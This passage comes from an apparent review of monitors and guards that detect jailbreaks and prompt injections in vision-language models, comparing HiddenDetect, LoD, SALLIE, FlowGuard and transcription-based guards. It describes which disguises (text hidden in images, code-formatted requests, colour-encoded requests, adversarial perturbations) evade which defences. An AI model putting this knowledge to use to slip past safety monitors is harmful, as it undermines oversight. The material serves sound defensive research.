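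The case for looking beyond the encoder is weaker than it appears from the table. Yan and colleagues built ML-ATD with examples of the simple attention attack, which probably explains the 80.1%, whereas the encoder check learned only from clean images. On two of the other attacks, ML-ATD led by only 5 to 7 points, and the encoder check had the higher AUROC. The ML-ATD figures are also averages of separate results for the encoder, the projector and the language model, so the best place for a monitor can't be determined from them.

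### Looking for signs of refusal

A jailbreak has to stop a safety-trained model from refusing, but traces of the refusal may remain in its activations. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built a monitor that looks for these traces. They collected words that models use when they refuse, such as "sorry" and "unable", and made a vector *r* with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for refusal words and 0 for the rest. For each new input, the monitor takes the last token's activation at layer *l* and converts it into a score for every vocabulary token, as in the logit lens described earlier. With $h_l$ for that list of scores, the strength of the refusal signal is

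$$F_l=\frac{h_l\cdot r}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

Jiang and colleagues used a few safe and unsafe examples to choose the range of layers where the signal separates the two groups better than it does at the final layer. The monitor, which needs no training, combines the signal over that range and raises an alarm if the total is high enough.

The average AUROC across two collections of text-based requests and two of image-based ones was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL. For LLaVA, it ranged from 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench to 0.846 on the other image collection.

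Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaked in later layers when a jailbreak included an image, and that attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. They suggest that combining image and text delays the model's safety response. A monitor that watched only early layers could therefore miss the signal for the attacks most likely to succeed.

### Learning what harmless inputs look like

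HiddenDetect depends on a list of refusal words. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, replaced the list with trained classifiers, but gave them no examples of jailbreaks. Their method, LoD, has two steps:

1. At each layer, a probe learns to tell harmless questions about pictures from openly harmful requests. For a new input, the probes produce a list of probabilities, one per layer, that the request is harmful.
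2. A small network called an *autoencoder* learns to compress and rebuild these lists, using harmless inputs only. It rebuilds familiar lists accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm:

$$\delta=\lVert \hat S-S\rVert^2$$

*S* is the list of probabilities and $\hat S$ is the rebuilt version. The idea is that a jailbreak lowers the probability of harm at many layers, but the resulting pattern still differs from that of a harmless question. Training used 100 pairs of inputs for the probes and 320 harmless inputs for the autoencoder, and took about 14 seconds.

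All six jailbreaks in the test were therefore new to the monitor. Four disguised the request and two used adversarial perturbations. The AUROC averaged 0.982 for LLaVA-1.6, 0.984 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 for CogVLM. The table gives the more demanding measure, the average share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | What it examines | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
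| MirrorCheck | Image and a reconstruction of it | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| CIDER | Image before and after noise removal | 4.7% | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| JailGuard | Answers to altered copies of the input | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| GradSafe | Gradients inside the model | 9.0% | 64.7% | 17.6% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations | 26.5% | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| LoD | Activations | 48.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% |

Monitors that work inside the model clearly did better than those that don't, but one with an AUROC of 0.982 on LLaVA still missed half of the attacks. The averages also hide that LoD caught none of the attacks from MML, which splits a disguised request between image and text, on any of the three models, even though its AUROC for that attack on LLaVA was 0.965. With a threshold loose enough to flag about 10% of harmless inputs, LoD caught nearly all of the same attacks.

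A few harmless inputs must have scored higher than every MML attack. Liang and colleagues show one possible example, a request to write Python code that reproduces a figure. Their test set had 400 harmless inputs, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only four false alarms, and a few unusual pictures can greatly change the detection rate.

An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), reported an average AUROC of 0.9999 for all three models. It used five of the six attacks, but the extra attack doesn't explain the decline, since the revised figure for LLaVA on the original five is 0.980. Other details of the test must have mattered, perhaps the choice of harmless inputs.

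Liang and colleagues' probes could distinguish harmful from harmless inputs with over 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, compared with about the tenth in text-only models. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding that images delay the refusal signal. Both findings could be right, since information about harm might appear in a model well before the refusal signal does. But the probes may have detected differences in subject and style rather than harm, because the harmless inputs were short questions about pictures and the harmful ones came from a collection of dangerous requests.

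### A monitor that covers prompt injection

HiddenDetect and LoD were designed for jailbreaks. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, tested a monitor on both jailbreaks and prompt injections, in text and in images. SALLIE stores the last token's activations from about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs. For a new input, it finds the *k* most similar stored activations at each layer and counts how many came from malicious inputs. With $m_l$ for that count at layer *l*, and a chosen range of layers $\mathcal L$, the score is

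$$\bar p=\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}\frac{m_l}{k}$$

If *k* is 5 and three layers have 5, 4 and 3 malicious neighbours, the score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8. The check takes one pass through the model, before it generates any output.

The researchers compared three ways of setting up the monitor. In the *shared* setting, every model uses the same *k*, layer range, degree of compression and threshold. In the *threshold-only* setting, developers adjust the threshold for each model and keep the other three the same. In the *fully calibrated* setting, they choose all four separately for each model. The table gives F1 scores, which are lower when the monitor misses attacks or raises false alarms. A score of 1 means it did neither.

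| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold-only | Fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
| | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

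Changing only the threshold turned a poor image monitor into a very good one on Phi-3.5 and Gemma-4. The Gemma-4 result is more convincing because Azov and colleagues had excluded that model from the search for the shared settings. No setting worked well on SmolVLM2.

Azov and colleagues aimed to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs, but thresholds set on the calibration data did not always meet that target in the test. On Phi-3.5, the fully calibrated monitor caught all 646 attacks delivered as images but also flagged 11% of harmless images. The threshold-only version flagged no harmless images. PIShield, a text-based monitor calibrated to the same target, flagged every harmless input in the test.

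The fully calibrated monitor on Gemma-3 had no false alarms on images but missed 29% of image attacks. It caught 99% of the injections from one collection and none of the 140 from another. Neither collection was in the training data, but SALLIE was trained on other jailbreaks and injections, so this test is easier than one with no attacks in the training data.

In the same comparison, HiddenDetect missed every visual jailbreak and 91% of visual prompt injections when its threshold was strict enough to avoid false alarms on images. On text, it missed 17% of jailbreaks and 70% of injections. The gap on text makes sense because HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal, and prompt injections often ask for things a model wouldn't refuse.

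F1 scores can be a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic, since the test contained about 1,550 attacks and only 1,000 harmless inputs. On Phi-3.5, a method from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a higher overall F1 than SALLIE (0.91 compared with 0.87). But it flagged 32% of harmless text, while SALLIE flagged 0.5%. At those rates, a million harmless text requests would produce 320,000 false alarms with the first method and 5,000 with SALLIE.

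A simpler option is to ask another multimodal model whether the input is an attack. In Azov and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-Mini missed 33% of visual jailbreaks and 23% of visual injections, but flagged only 0.2% of harmless images. At those rates, if one input in 10,000 were an attack, 3–4% of the inputs it flagged would be attacks. That is better than most of the activation monitors here, but the test set was so small that 0.2% of it is only one or two images.

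### Comparing the picture with the words

FlowGuard looks for inputs whose image and text combine in an unusual way. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, presented it at the machine learning conference ICML. The monitor runs the model three times: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and with the image and text together. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first token of the answer. With $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$ for the three distributions, FlowGuard computes four numbers:

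$$U_v=D_{KL}(P_{mm}\Vert P_t),\qquad U_t=D_{KL}(P_{mm}\Vert P_v)$$

$$R=1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\Vert P_v),\qquad S=\frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2}-H(P_{mm})$$

$D_{KL}$ and JSD measure how much two distributions differ, and entropy, *H*, measures uncertainty. $U_v$ is large when adding the image changes the prediction a lot, and $U_t$ is large when adding the text does. *R* is high when the text alone and the image alone lead to similar predictions. *S* is positive if combining them makes the model more certain. For example, if the text-only and image-only runs each have an entropy of 3 bits, *S* is 2 when the combined run has 1 bit and −1 when it has 4 bits.

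An outlier detector learns the normal range of these four numbers from 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs, with no attacks in its training data, and flags anything that looks different. FlowGuard needs only the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide, so it can run without access to the model's activations.

The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B for requests from MM-SafetyBench. Llama Guard 4 is a safety classifier that reads both images and text.

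| Attack | No defence | CIDER | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with many examples of compliance | 58.4% | 53.9% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| FigStep (written words in the image) | 84.0% | 15.6% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 51.0% | 11.2% | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Optimised image and text together | 96.0% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| Request encoded in colours | 94.8% | 23.9% | 20.2% | 9.1% |

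FlowGuard had its clearest advantage against attacks that combined image and text. The conventional classifier did better on written words and on text. With FlowGuard in place, the average attack success rate was 7.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model and 10.4% on GPT-4.1-mini.

CIDER looks much better here than in Liang and colleagues' test, but it also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions about low-quality photographs, from 56.2% to 35.2%. A defence can greatly reduce successful attacks by also interfering with many ordinary pictures, which attack success rates alone don't show.

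Yeon and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 2.4% for FlowGuard, but the rate may be higher on difficult photographs such as those in VizWiz, where FlowGuard lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, to 53.8%. If false alarms were equally common for correct and incorrect answers, it flagged about 4% of those inputs. FlowGuard also learned what is normal from short questions about photographs, so it might flag a harmless request to summarise a contract or write code from a diagram.

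Agreement between the image and the text was a poor warning sign by itself. *R* alone had an AUROC of about 0.32, worse than guessing, on VLSU, a collection of requests that become harmful in combination. *S* alone scored above 0.88 on the collections of attacks. FlowGuard therefore seems to work mainly by detecting that the combination leaves the model unusually uncertain, and much less by detecting disagreement.

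The same kind of outlier detector did badly when Yeon and colleagues gave it the final layer's raw activations. The optimised image-and-text attack still succeeded 52.8% of the time, and average accuracy on harmless questions fell by 16.5 points. Activations vary for many harmless reasons, which is presumably why LoD reduces each layer to a single probability before looking for outliers.

Researchers have done little testing against adaptive attackers. In the few small tests so far, evading detection tended to make attacks weaker, but those results don't show that any monitor would withstand a determined attacker.

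### Turning the picture into text

Developers already have many *guards*, which are classifiers that decide whether a text request is harmful. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) examined why guards miss requests hidden in pictures. When the request is in an image, a text-only guard receives only a harmless placeholder, and the four text-only guards in the study blocked none of these requests. Once the multimodal model had transcribed the pictures, the guards blocked 67–90%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the guards can judge these requests but never receive them.

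They checked this by including a fifth guard, GuardReasoner-VL, which already reads images. If the other guards miss attacks because they cannot read images, transcription should help this one much less. The table shows how many percentage points transcription added to each guard's blocking rate, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the protected model.

| Guard | Reads images | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
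|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | No | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | No | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Yes | +17 | +28 |

The result supports the explanation well, although WildGuard blocked 9% of the attacks in this run without a transcript, so the zero block rate doesn't hold in every test. The harmless requests came from a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and everyday pictures should cause fewer false alarms. Even so, the eightfold difference between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard shows that the false alarm rate depends mostly on the guard.

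The guards also missed many attacks when they had the full text. They blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests disguised as computer code.

After transcription, the full defence has the multimodal model restate the request in plain language and gives the guard the restated version. Restating loses information. The transcripts kept about 80% of the original request's content words, and the restated versions about 40%. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a check of the earlier text, and the defence blocks the request if the guard flags either version.

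The defence was tested against an attacker who can choose among eleven disguises, six in images and five in text. A request counts as broken if any of them works. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Defence | Requests broken | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard with restated request | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard, screening both versions | 43% | 83.3% |
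| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 with restated request | 78% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, screening both versions | 49% | 35.5% |

Restating made Llama Guard 3 less effective because it removed the code that the guard recognised as suspicious. Screening both the original and the restated request helped every guard, but none of the 30 combinations of guard, model and defence brought the share of broken requests to 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless ones. In a test with one guard and one model, adding a defence that paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote lowered the share of broken requests to 30%, with 84% of harmless requests refused.

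The average success rate of single attacks would have made all of these defences look far safer. With a guard in place, each disguise succeeded only 17–20% of the time on average, but the share of requests that at least one disguise broke was about four times as high, because different disguises broke different requests.

Zhang and colleagues excluded adversarial perturbations because a transcript contains only what is legible. Their system also passes the original image to the model after screening, so a perturbation could still work. ECSO, an older defence, replaces the image with a description of it. In Yeon and colleagues' tests, this cut the success rate of FigStep from 84.0% to 9.8% and of an adversarial perturbation from 51.0% to 6.7%. It barely affected the text attack with many examples, whose success rate fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. Against Zhang and colleagues' eleven disguises,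 86% of requests still succeeded.

Replacing the picture with a text description creates a true bottleneck, as transcribing speech does, but a perturbation that fools the encoder can also corrupt the description. The description also loses detail, which lowers accuracy. With ECSO, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 76.5% on ordinary questions about photographs and from 56.2% to 51.2% on VizWiz.
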